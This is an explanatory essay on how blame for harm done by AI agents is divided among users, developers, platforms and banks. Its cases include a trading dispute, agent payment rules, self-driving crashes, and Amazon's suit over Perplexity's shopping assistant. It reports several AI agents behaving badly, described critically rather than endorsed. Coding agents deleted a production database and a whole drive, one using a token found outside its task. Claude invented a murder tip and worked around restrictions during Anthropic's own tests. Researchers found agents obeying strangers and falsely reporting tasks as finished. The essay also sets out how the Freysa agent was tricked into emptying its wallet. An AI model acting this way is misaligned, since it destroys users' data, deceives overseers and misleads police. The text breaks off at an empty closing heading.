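A court in Singapore had to decide what to do about automated trades made at about 250 times the market rate. On 19 April 2017, a firm called B2C2 used its own program to make 13 such trades, selling ether for bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. According to Legal Wires, a site that summarises court decisions, the cause was Quoine's failure to make necessary changes to critical operating systems.

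The failure cut off the flow of ordinary offers on the exchange. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme fallback price, ten bitcoin for one ether, for when the program lacked market data. Quoine's platform meanwhile calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade needed to close their positions, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. When Quoine's staff noticed, they cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

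Quoine argued that its two customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Since no person had watched the two programs trade, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and four of the five chose the programmer's. Fountain Court (2020), a barristers' chambers, explains that the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer.

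The judges considered what B2C2's programmer was thinking between writing the program and the moment of the trade. Quoine had an email he sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that the email didn't help Quoine because it showed, at most, what he thought after learning about the trades. He had planned for missing data, and the judges did not find that he had planned to exploit somebody's mistake.

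Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades, even though its software error had given B2C2 a windfall (RPC, *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, 2021). But the judges rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed about the mistake. He thought a court should be able to undo the trades if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something fundamental had gone wrong, even though nobody looked until the next day.

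The majority's test suits a program like B2C2's, which always does the same thing with the same data, because the programmer chose the fallback price and a court can ask him why. It suits an agent built on a language model less well. Perhaps nobody set the price that Marcus's agent offers, and the people who trained the model will never have thought about his trade. A court that asked what they knew about it would nearly always find they knew nothing, so almost any absurd bargain would stand. Mance's question is easier to answer for these agents, and it is closer to the UNCITRAL rule on what the other party should have known.

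### Whom investors blame

Investors may blame someone else for a loss even when a court would find no breach of contract or duty. People who pick their own shares tend to sell the ones that have gained and keep the ones that have lost, probably because selling at a loss means admitting a mistake. With actively managed funds, they do the opposite and sell the losers. *Looking for Someone to Blame* (Chang, Solomon and Westerfield, 2016) suggests that a fund's investors can blame the manager, and that selling the fund is a way of firing that person. In the paper's experiment, reminding people that someone else was choosing the investments made them more likely to sell losing funds.

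The experiment is evidence of what people do with their money, and blame is the proposed explanation. If that explanation is right, users who delegate to an AI agent should feel less at fault than users who pick the same shares themselves, and should be quick to switch the agent off after a loss. But the experiment used human managers, so neither prediction necessarily follows.

People may not blame an algorithm more than a human adviser. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, Germann and Merkle let young adults tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. After an error, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human manager.

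In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. They blamed an AI adviser more than a human one and trusted it less. Describing the AI in human terms made no significant difference.

In the bank-hacking studies, by contrast, people blamed the human more, but for a deliberate crime, whereas the adviser made an honest mistake. People often forgive a human for such a mistake, and they may expect software not to make one. A poor investment is more like bad advice than hacking a bank, so the healthcare result is probably the better guide, although the loss in that story came from medical advice.

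Among the same participants, those who saw deeper human-like qualities in the AI tended to blame the platform less. This is only a correlation from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't show that a company could escape blame by giving its investment agent a personality.

Self-blame is harder to predict. Marcus chose the agent, decided how much to give it and could have checked the account. Some users in his position might blame themselves, as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did when they imagined having an AI partner. But the fund research suggests that people who lose their own money, as Marcus did, welcome someone else to blame. A direct test would have people lose the same amount through their own choice, a human adviser's and an AI agent's, and ask them to rate separately how much they blame themselves, the adviser and the company.

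### Did the user authorise the purchase?

Most people will let an agent spend their money before they let it invest. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. All the payments are within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

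The family's first call will probably be to the bank. What the bank owes them depends partly on the kind of card.

American law limits how much a consumer can lose when a thief uses their debit card. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a banking trade group, puts the limit at $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. If a customer disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it.

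These limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. Under the official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives a card to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the customer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make payments. For example, if a customer lends his brother a card to buy milk and the brother buys a television, the customer bears the loss.

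It is not clear whether an AI agent is like the brother. Goodwin's law firm alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the matter largely settled and treats human and AI helpers alike, but the bankers' paper leaves it open. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could read this in two ways, and both leave the customer with the loss. It could decide that the customer gave the card to the company running the agent, so the rule about the brother applies, or it could treat the agent as a tool, so the customer made the payment.

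Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks could have to pay for agents' mistakes, because the rules also require them to correct "incorrect" transfers. That phrase seems to fit a bank that sends the wrong amount better than an agent that picks the wrong hotel. A hijacked agent is a harder case because the law protects a customer whose card details a fraudster obtained by deception, but a fraudster who talks an agent into paying may never obtain those details.

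A credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use is limited to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this exception arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Customers can also dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the customer wins, the seller usually bears the loss in practice.

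That may help the family, but it is hard on the airline, which sold a valid ticket to a customer whose agent asked for it. Goodwin worries about "buyer's remorse dressed up" as a proper dispute. It also gives a case in which the customer has a reasonable complaint. An agent books a connecting flight that satisfies every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller never asked for enough time to make the connection, since most people wouldn't think to.

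A company and its bank can agree in advance on a security procedure for payments. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. A business that gives its AI agent the credentials for this procedure is therefore taking a large risk.

These rules mainly settle disputes between customers and banks. They don't decide whether the company that runs the agent must reimburse the user. Goodwin expects courts to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A $200 mistake is hardly worth taking to court, and the bankers' paper reports that participants at its symposium doubted consumers would bring many small claims. Most online providers also use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports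 that an enforcement attorney from New York said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. No general rule yet requires this.

### What the payment companies promise

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents pay without seeing the user's real card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check in which the user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that this approval creates a record of what the user authorised, and that the seller still handles returns and customer service. Existing card protections apply to eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

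A user who approves red shoes on a confirmation screen has little ground to complain that they aren't green. But the screen has to show the details that matter. "Two flights, $940" is less useful than a summary that says the tickets are non-refundable and gives the dates, so the user can see that they're for the wrong weekend.

Users may not keep checking each purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman welcomes this and considers an agent that needs approval for everything just a faster checkout button. But users who no longer see each purchase can't catch errors, so someone else has to prevent the errors or pay for them.

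American Express has offered to pay for some of these errors. Luke Gebb, an executive there, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that if a customer asks for green shoes and a registered agent buys a non-refundable red pair, "we're covering that". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future service and sets narrower terms than Gebb's remark suggests. The agent must be registered and must send American Express the purchase intent the customer confirmed. The purchase must differ from that intent, and the customer must first try to return it. Claims may fail if the request used subjective words such as "best" or "really nice".

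This last exclusion is understandable, because nobody can prove that a hotel wasn't nice. But it also leaves out many of the requests people want an agent for, unlike Marcus's request for green shoes, which he could have found himself.

American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). Visa has mostly promised controls. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users will be able to set spending caps, limit which shops an agent may use and require approvals, while Visa handles fraud detection, disputes and refunds. Visa also requires agent platforms to register, check the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. A platform that does all this may avoid fines from Visa, but Goodwin notes that its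 users can still sue it.

Google has built a protocol that stores signed records of what a user asked for and approved. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that the records can show what information each participant received, but don't help a user whose agent bought something unapproved. They would at least settle what the user's instructions said.

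If the shop won't take back the red shoes, the user's position probably depends on the method of payment.

| Method of payment | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Debit card | The user |
| Ordinary credit card | The user, or the shop if the user wins a dispute |
| American Express card, registered agent, and "green" in the confirmed request | American Express, once its protection applies |
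| Cryptocurrency | The user |

The same mistake by the same agent can therefore cost three different parties money, and the company that built the agent isn't among them. Wagman proposes deciding in advance that the loss falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card companies have done something similar with chip cards, making the party that hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Under Wagman's approach, a provider would pay when its agent ignored a clear limit, because the provider can build one check for all its users. A user who wanted a beach hotel but never said so would bear more of the loss if the agent booked a hotel elsewhere.

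Wagman doubts that the industry will agree by itself on who bears the loss, since each company would prefer that someone else did. American Express is a partial exception, presumably because customers who trust its protection will use its cards.

### An agent that gave away its wallet

Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold and send money without a card company in between. The bankers' paper warns that such new payment systems may cost less but lack the protections card users expect. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that the victim also cannot recover anything from the agent, so a court has to find a user, developer or platform to hold liable.

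In November 2024, anonymous developers gave an AI agent called Freysa control of a cryptocurrency wallet and instructed it never to send the money to anyone. Members of the public could pay a fee to try to persuade it to release the money, and most of the fees went into the wallet. The 482nd attempt succeeded. The message redefined the command for sending money as the one for receiving it, then offered a $100 contribution. Freysa used the command to accept the contribution, which sent the winner everything in the wallet, about $47,000.

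Freysa was a game, so the winner kept the money and nobody was cheated. Using the same message on Marcus's agent would be fraud, and the sender would deserve most of the blame. Marcus would still have to find the sender to recover the money, because he couldn't ask a bank to reverse the payment. He could reasonably blame the deployer too if his savings were protected only by an instruction that a stranger could persuade the agent to ignore. A spending limit in the wallet's software that the agent couldn't change would have stopped the payment, however persuasive the message.

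## Who is blamed when an AI agent deletes data or intrudes on other people's systems?

Deleted files, unlike lost money, may be impossible to replace. In two widely discussed cases, a person asked a coding agent to do a small task and lost a large amount of data. People then argued about who should have stopped the agent.

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, Jer Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted his company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. Crane founded PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, and that request deleted both the database and its backups.

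A summary on bubbles.town describes how the deletion happened. The agent was doing routine work in a test version of the system when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token had been made for adding and removing web addresses, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway required no confirmation for the deletion, which took nine seconds, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

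Accounts differ on what Crane had permitted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the failure to letting the agent work with production-level access, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent that access. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised what the token could do. If so, Crane had made the deletion possible without permitting it, and was at most careless.

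Crane blamed "systemic failures" and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". His post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the discussion and helped restore data within an hour, but getting the business running again took 30 hours. The rental companies had not chosen Cursor or Railway, and Crane wrote that some of them could not operate without his software. The companies could reasonably expect PocketOS to answer for the outage, whoever was to blame for the deletion.

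Crane also asked the agent to explain itself and called its reply a written confession. The Verge advised readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution. A language model can write a plausible explanation of a deletion afterward, but the explanation is not a record of what led to it, so the log of commands and requests is better evidence.

### A photographer's D: drive

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool with an AI agent, to build a simple program for rating photos and sorting them automatically (How-To Geek, *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive*, 2025). While troubleshooting, he needed to restart a server, which meant clearing a cache of temporary files.

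AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* dates the deletion to 27 November 2025. The agent ran a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, but aimed it at the whole D: drive and used an option that turns off Windows' confirmation prompt. Tassos could not recover most of the files, but another drive already had backups of most of what he lost. Google said it knew about the report and was investigating.

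Tassos had been using "Turbo mode", which lets the agent run commands without asking. People on Reddit criticised him for that, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. The agent apologised and called the deletion "a critical failure on my part". Tassos accepted some responsibility but argued that the blame was shared: "the user for trusting it and the creator for designing a system" without safeguards against obviously dangerous commands.

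His critics had a point, since a user who turns off approvals gives up the easiest way of catching a bad command. But he had let the agent run commands without his review so it could build a photo sorter, and people who accept that may expect mistakes in the photo sorter but not the loss of a drive. Google had also invited people like him to use Antigravity. Windows Central quotes its marketing, which called the product "built for user trust" and named hobbyists as well as professional developers among its users. A company that sells to hobbyists can't assume they know which commands can wipe a drive, as a professional might.

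Google may have less of an excuse in later cases, because a company is better able to prevent a harm it can foresee. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), posted on Google's developer forum in July, a user reported that Antigravity had wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop. If this one user's account is accurate, the deletion happened after Google had known for months that something similar could happen.

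### Who could have prevented the deletions?

People who argue about these cases usually complain that the user gave the agent too much access, that the tool should have asked first, or that the storage service should have made deletion reversible. All three can be true at once. The table shows each party's capacity to prevent the deletion, as the Path Model defines it.

| Party | PocketOS | Antigravity |
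|---|---|---|
| The user | Keep the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup with another company | Leave Turbo mode off and back up the drive |
| The maker of the tool | Block deletions outside the test system, or ask first | Block deletions outside the project's folder, or ask first, even in Turbo mode |
| The host | Limit what the token can do, require confirmation, and keep backups elsewhere | None, because the files were on the user's own computer |

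At PocketOS, Railway probably had the most capacity to prevent the loss. It designed the tokens and knew what they could do, while Crane apparently didn't know. Its safeguards would also have worked against a thief or a tired employee, who could have deleted the same volume with the same token. Cooper's quick help shows that recovery was possible, much as the judges in Hamm took Aesthetify's quick repair as proof that it could control its chatbot. The comparison has limits, because helping one customer after a public outcry is easier than giving every customer a way to undo a deletion.

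Rental companies relied on Crane to keep their records safe, so he still had a duty to keep a recent copy that his host could not delete. He could have arranged this without knowing anything about AI, and it would have protected him from many other accidents too. The strongest complaint against him therefore concerns backups.

The maker of the tool is harder to judge. Users can't carefully review hundreds of requests, so it is better for a tool to ask for approval only before destructive commands than before every command, but it then has to recognise which commands are destructive. That should be fairly easy when a command names an entire drive. It is harder when a command sends a request to an outside company's server, because the effect depends on what that company does with the request. Google therefore had less excuse than Cursor, even though Tassos had turned approvals off and Crane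 had not knowingly given the agent access to the live data.

Tassos also had no host to blame or ask for help. Windows normally moves deleted files to the Recycle Bin, but the command the agent used skips it. Google could have had the agent move files there instead, and the same mistake would have been only a nuisance. Safeguards like this reduce the harm even when people disagree about who was careless.

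Most of the public comments came from people with technical knowledge, who may expect more of users than others would. The commenters had also read different versions of the facts, whereas the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which included a data-loss case, all read the same story.

### Agents that take orders from strangers

Crane and Tassos had given the agents their tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when other people give the orders. They set up agents with email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and some tried to make them misbehave. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and took destructive actions. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

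One agent disabled its owner's email set-up after a stranger asked it to protect a secret. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the stranger, the agent, the owner who didn't restrict access, the makers of the agent software, or the developer of the model. They leave the question open and call on lawyers and policymakers to address it.

When a stranger's request leads an agent to cause damage, blame depends partly on what the stranger wanted. A stranger who intended the damage has to justify it. If the request was innocent, nobody intended the harm, and the missing access controls matter most.

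### Shopping on Amazon against Amazon's wishes

An agent can also do what its user wants on a system whose owner doesn't want it there. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

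Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from users' password-protected accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Perplexity had the user's permission but entered "without authorization by Amazon", so in her view the user's consent was not enough.

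The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It had suspended her order during the appeal, and on 4 August it cancelled the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the computer fraud law.

The judges noted that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it "cannot operate wholly independently". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* summarises the reasoning that it is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. The institute had joined two civil liberties groups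 in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court turned Amazon down again on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that this left the August ruling in place, so Comet could keep shopping on Amazon. That ruling concerned only whether to block Comet while the lawsuit continued. Retail Insight Network adds that the judges limited it to the facts before them and set no general rule about agents or other kinds of liability.

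The courts in Canada and Germany also treated AI as a tool, but in those cases a company was using it. A shopping assistant is used by a private person, so the same reasoning suggests blaming that person rather than the company that built it. That suits users as long as they have a right to be on the site. But if an assistant did damage there, Perplexity might argue that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. The August ruling does not decide such a case, and the assistant's reliance on Perplexity's servers could be a reason to blame Perplexity.

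The reasoning may also apply less well to other agents. A Comet user asks for a product, and the assistant works through the user's browser. An agent that runs overnight on its developer's computers and picks the shops itself depends much less on its user, so a court could find that its developer accesses the shops.

Whatever the law requires, Perplexity acted on purpose, knowing that Amazon objected, so under the Path Model blame depends on its reasons. Protecting consumer choice is a respectable reason. Judge Milan Smith wrote that blocking the assistant "would impair consumer choice", and a shop that can block such tools could shut out those that send customers to cheaper rivals. Refusing to identify the assistant is harder to defend, because customers can have a good claim to use a helper without having a claim to hide it from the shop.

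### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running the model in one of its own tests. The company was the user, deployer and developer at once, so there was no customer or other company to blame.

The model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described a real killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact details blank, which the form allowed. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

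Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This explains how the test went wrong but is a poor excuse, because nobody can list every bad thing an agent might do, and a human assistant with the same instructions would know not to invent a murder witness. Anthropic also chose to run the test on random live websites, some of which were bound to have forms that real people read.

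Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a police statement that called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police told technology companies to take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

Most of that delay was a failure to notice the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. An agent that can contact strangers needs someone, or another program, to check what it sends soon enough to correct it. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, it could have called the police immediately, though it may have needed some of the nine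 days to work out what had happened.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other incidents on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Besides submitting forms, models had exploited a software flaw, got around limits on their browsing tool and obtained data without paying a required fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems true of the tip, but partly because it happened to go to spam. Otherwise, a detective might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist, or a family might have been given false hope.

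The disclosure followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that models under test had reached real-world systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The White House responded to Anthropic's October report by requiring AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. Officials said the process "is not optional", according to Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

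Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built a tool to detect and block such behaviour, which stopped every case in the report in testing. These measures suggest that Anthropic could have prevented at least some of the incidents, though it designed the tool after seeing them. Still, it published its failure eleven days after finding the tip, whereas AXA Rosenberg hid its coding error for months.

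Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. By Crane's account, an agent at PocketOS did something similar when it had the wrong credentials and went looking for others. Anthropic's report doesn't cover that case, and the models were different. But the company says it is removing training environments that reward working around obstacles, so a developer has some ability to prevent this behaviour before any user sets a permission. The argument over PocketOS focused mostly on Crane, Cursor and Railway, and Anthropic probably deserved more of the attention.

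## Who is blamed when a self-driving car takes a dangerous route?

How much blame the person in the car gets for a dangerous route depends largely on whether they were driving, supervising the car or only riding in it. They may not notice anything wrong until they reach the hazard. The route can kill someone, whereas files deleted by an agent can sometimes be recovered from a backup.

Suppose Priya is going to the station on a night when a storm has flooded the usual road. Her phone might direct her along that road while she drives. Her car might drive itself along it while she has to watch and be ready to take over. Or a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, might take her that way. The software makes the same mistake in all three cases, but Priya's chance of correcting it gets smaller from one case to the next.

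| Arrangement | Who picks the route | Who drives | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation aid | The app, unless the driver ignores it | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| Supervised car | The driver, or navigation software the driver follows | The driving system | The driver, if they are watching and have time |
| Driverless car | The company's software, once the passenger has given a destination | The driving system | The company, mostly through limits it sets in advance; the passenger can at most ask the car to stop |

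A product's name doesn't always reveal which arrangement applies. Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it.

### An AI assistant at a junction

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) is about an AI that warns the driver but doesn't plan routes or control the car. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car with right of way approaches. The AI was either active or inactive. When active, it gave spoken advice or made the steering wheel vibrate. Some participants read that the cars crashed, and others read that the driver avoided a crash. All participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

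After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the AI assistant had been active, and the AI's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided the crash, they held an active AI about as responsible as the driver. They therefore gave the AI far more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one, although they described it as a tool. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference.

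Longin and colleagues point out that people also tend to give human advisers more credit than blame. A simpler explanation may be enough here. If a driver stops safely after a warning, the warning seems to have worked, but after a crash it isn't obvious that the warning contributed to the crash.

In a follow-up study, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI. They held this system no more responsible when it was on than when it was off. They rated the driver 17 points less responsible when it was on, but that drop was not statistically significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people hold a device more responsible when it is labelled as AI, but weaker evidence that the label makes them hold the driver less responsible, because the 28-point drop with AI is not very different from the 17-point drop without it.

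A navigation app might get more blame than this assistant did, because the app chooses the route, and a driver sent down an unfamiliar road usually can't check that choice until they get there. When the assistant warns about an approaching car, the driver can look for themselves and decide what to do.

### The bridge that was no longer there

In September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home at night from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through a neighbourhood he didn't know. His car went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier, and he drowned in the creek below. There were no barriers or warning signs at the edge. His family sued Google a year later, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge. The family also sued companies that it said were responsible for the bridge and the land around it.

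The lawsuit relied heavily on what Google knew. A local resident had used the app's feedback feature in 2020 to report that the bridge was gone, and Google had confirmed that it was reviewing the report. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that it aimed to provide accurate directions.

If the family's allegations are correct, Paxson deserves little blame under the Path Model. Drivers must watch the road, and in daylight he could probably have seen the gap. But at night, without a barrier, he had little capacity to prevent the fall. Google could have removed the bridge from its map after the report. Whoever controlled the land could have blocked the road, which would also have protected people who weren't using an app.

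Google's best defence would be that it receives a huge number of reports, some of them wrong, and can't act on each one immediately. That would excuse a delay of days more easily than a delay of two years. A missing bridge is also more urgent than a misspelled shop name, so a company that can't check every report quickly should at least check reports of danger first.

### When the human has to supervise

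Experiments on self-driving cars have produced conflicting results about whether people blame the human or the machine more. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a survey of almost 5,000 people by researchers from the institute, MIT and the University of Exeter. In the survey's stories, a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. Either the human or the machine is the main driver, and the other can step in.

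When a human and a machine shared control of a car and only one made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever one it was. For example, the main driver might be on a safe course when the other took over and steered into a pedestrian. When both made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that the public would react too mildly to faults in automated cars because people would focus on the human who could have prevented the crash.

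Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed an automated driver more than a human driver in similar situations, even when the situation was harder for a machine. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both drivers.

The two experiments asked people to make different comparisons. In the first, a human and a machine failed together in one car. In the second, participants compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. People may expect a machine to drive better than a person, and judge it harshly when it fails alone, but still expect a human beside it to catch its mistakes. That would explain both results, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

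Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) partly tested this in *Who's to Blame?*. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants gave more blame to whoever broke a norm than to whoever followed one, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

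These results are evidence against the idea that people generally excuse machines or judge them harshly. They fit the finding that people blame whichever driver made the only mistake. They also make it more likely that the studies conflict because their stories differ, especially in whether a human had a duty to supervise. But Meier and colleagues left supervision out, so their results can't show that it causes the difference. An experiment could settle this by keeping the machine's mistake the same and changing only whether the human had to watch.

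Most of these experiments use stories about crashes that focus on the last few seconds. A route is usually chosen minutes earlier, from maps and traffic reports, before the danger is visible. Drivers have a duty to look out for pedestrians, but they may have no duty to look up road closures before following directions. So the experiments are little help in predicting how people would blame Priya for setting off along the flooded road. They are more useful once her headlights reach the water, because the question is then whether she or the car should have stopped.

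### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, and video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages.

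The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. Uber had also designed its system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to do so. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the staff in each car from two people to one.

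The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed as a contributing factor Uber's poor safety culture, which included weak supervision of its safety drivers and too little effort to keep them alert. It also mentioned that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona had supervised the tests too loosely. In the first days after the crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

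Uber compensated members of Herzberg's family in a settlement reached within two weeks, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. In 2019, a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone describes much of this. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She observed that automation had taken control away from human operators, but the public still blamed them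 as if they had it.

Vasquez is an imperfect example because she deserved blame. She had a brake pedal and steering wheel, her job was to watch the road, and the police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. But it is hard to stay alert while watching a machine drive well for long periods, and Uber had removed both the second employee and the automatic braking that might have made up for a lapse. Porter and colleagues' point that a duty has to be achievable therefore applies, at least in part. It was less unfair that the authorities punished Vasquez than that no one who had designed the tests faced a comparable penalty.

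### Does the Tesla verdict fit the pattern?

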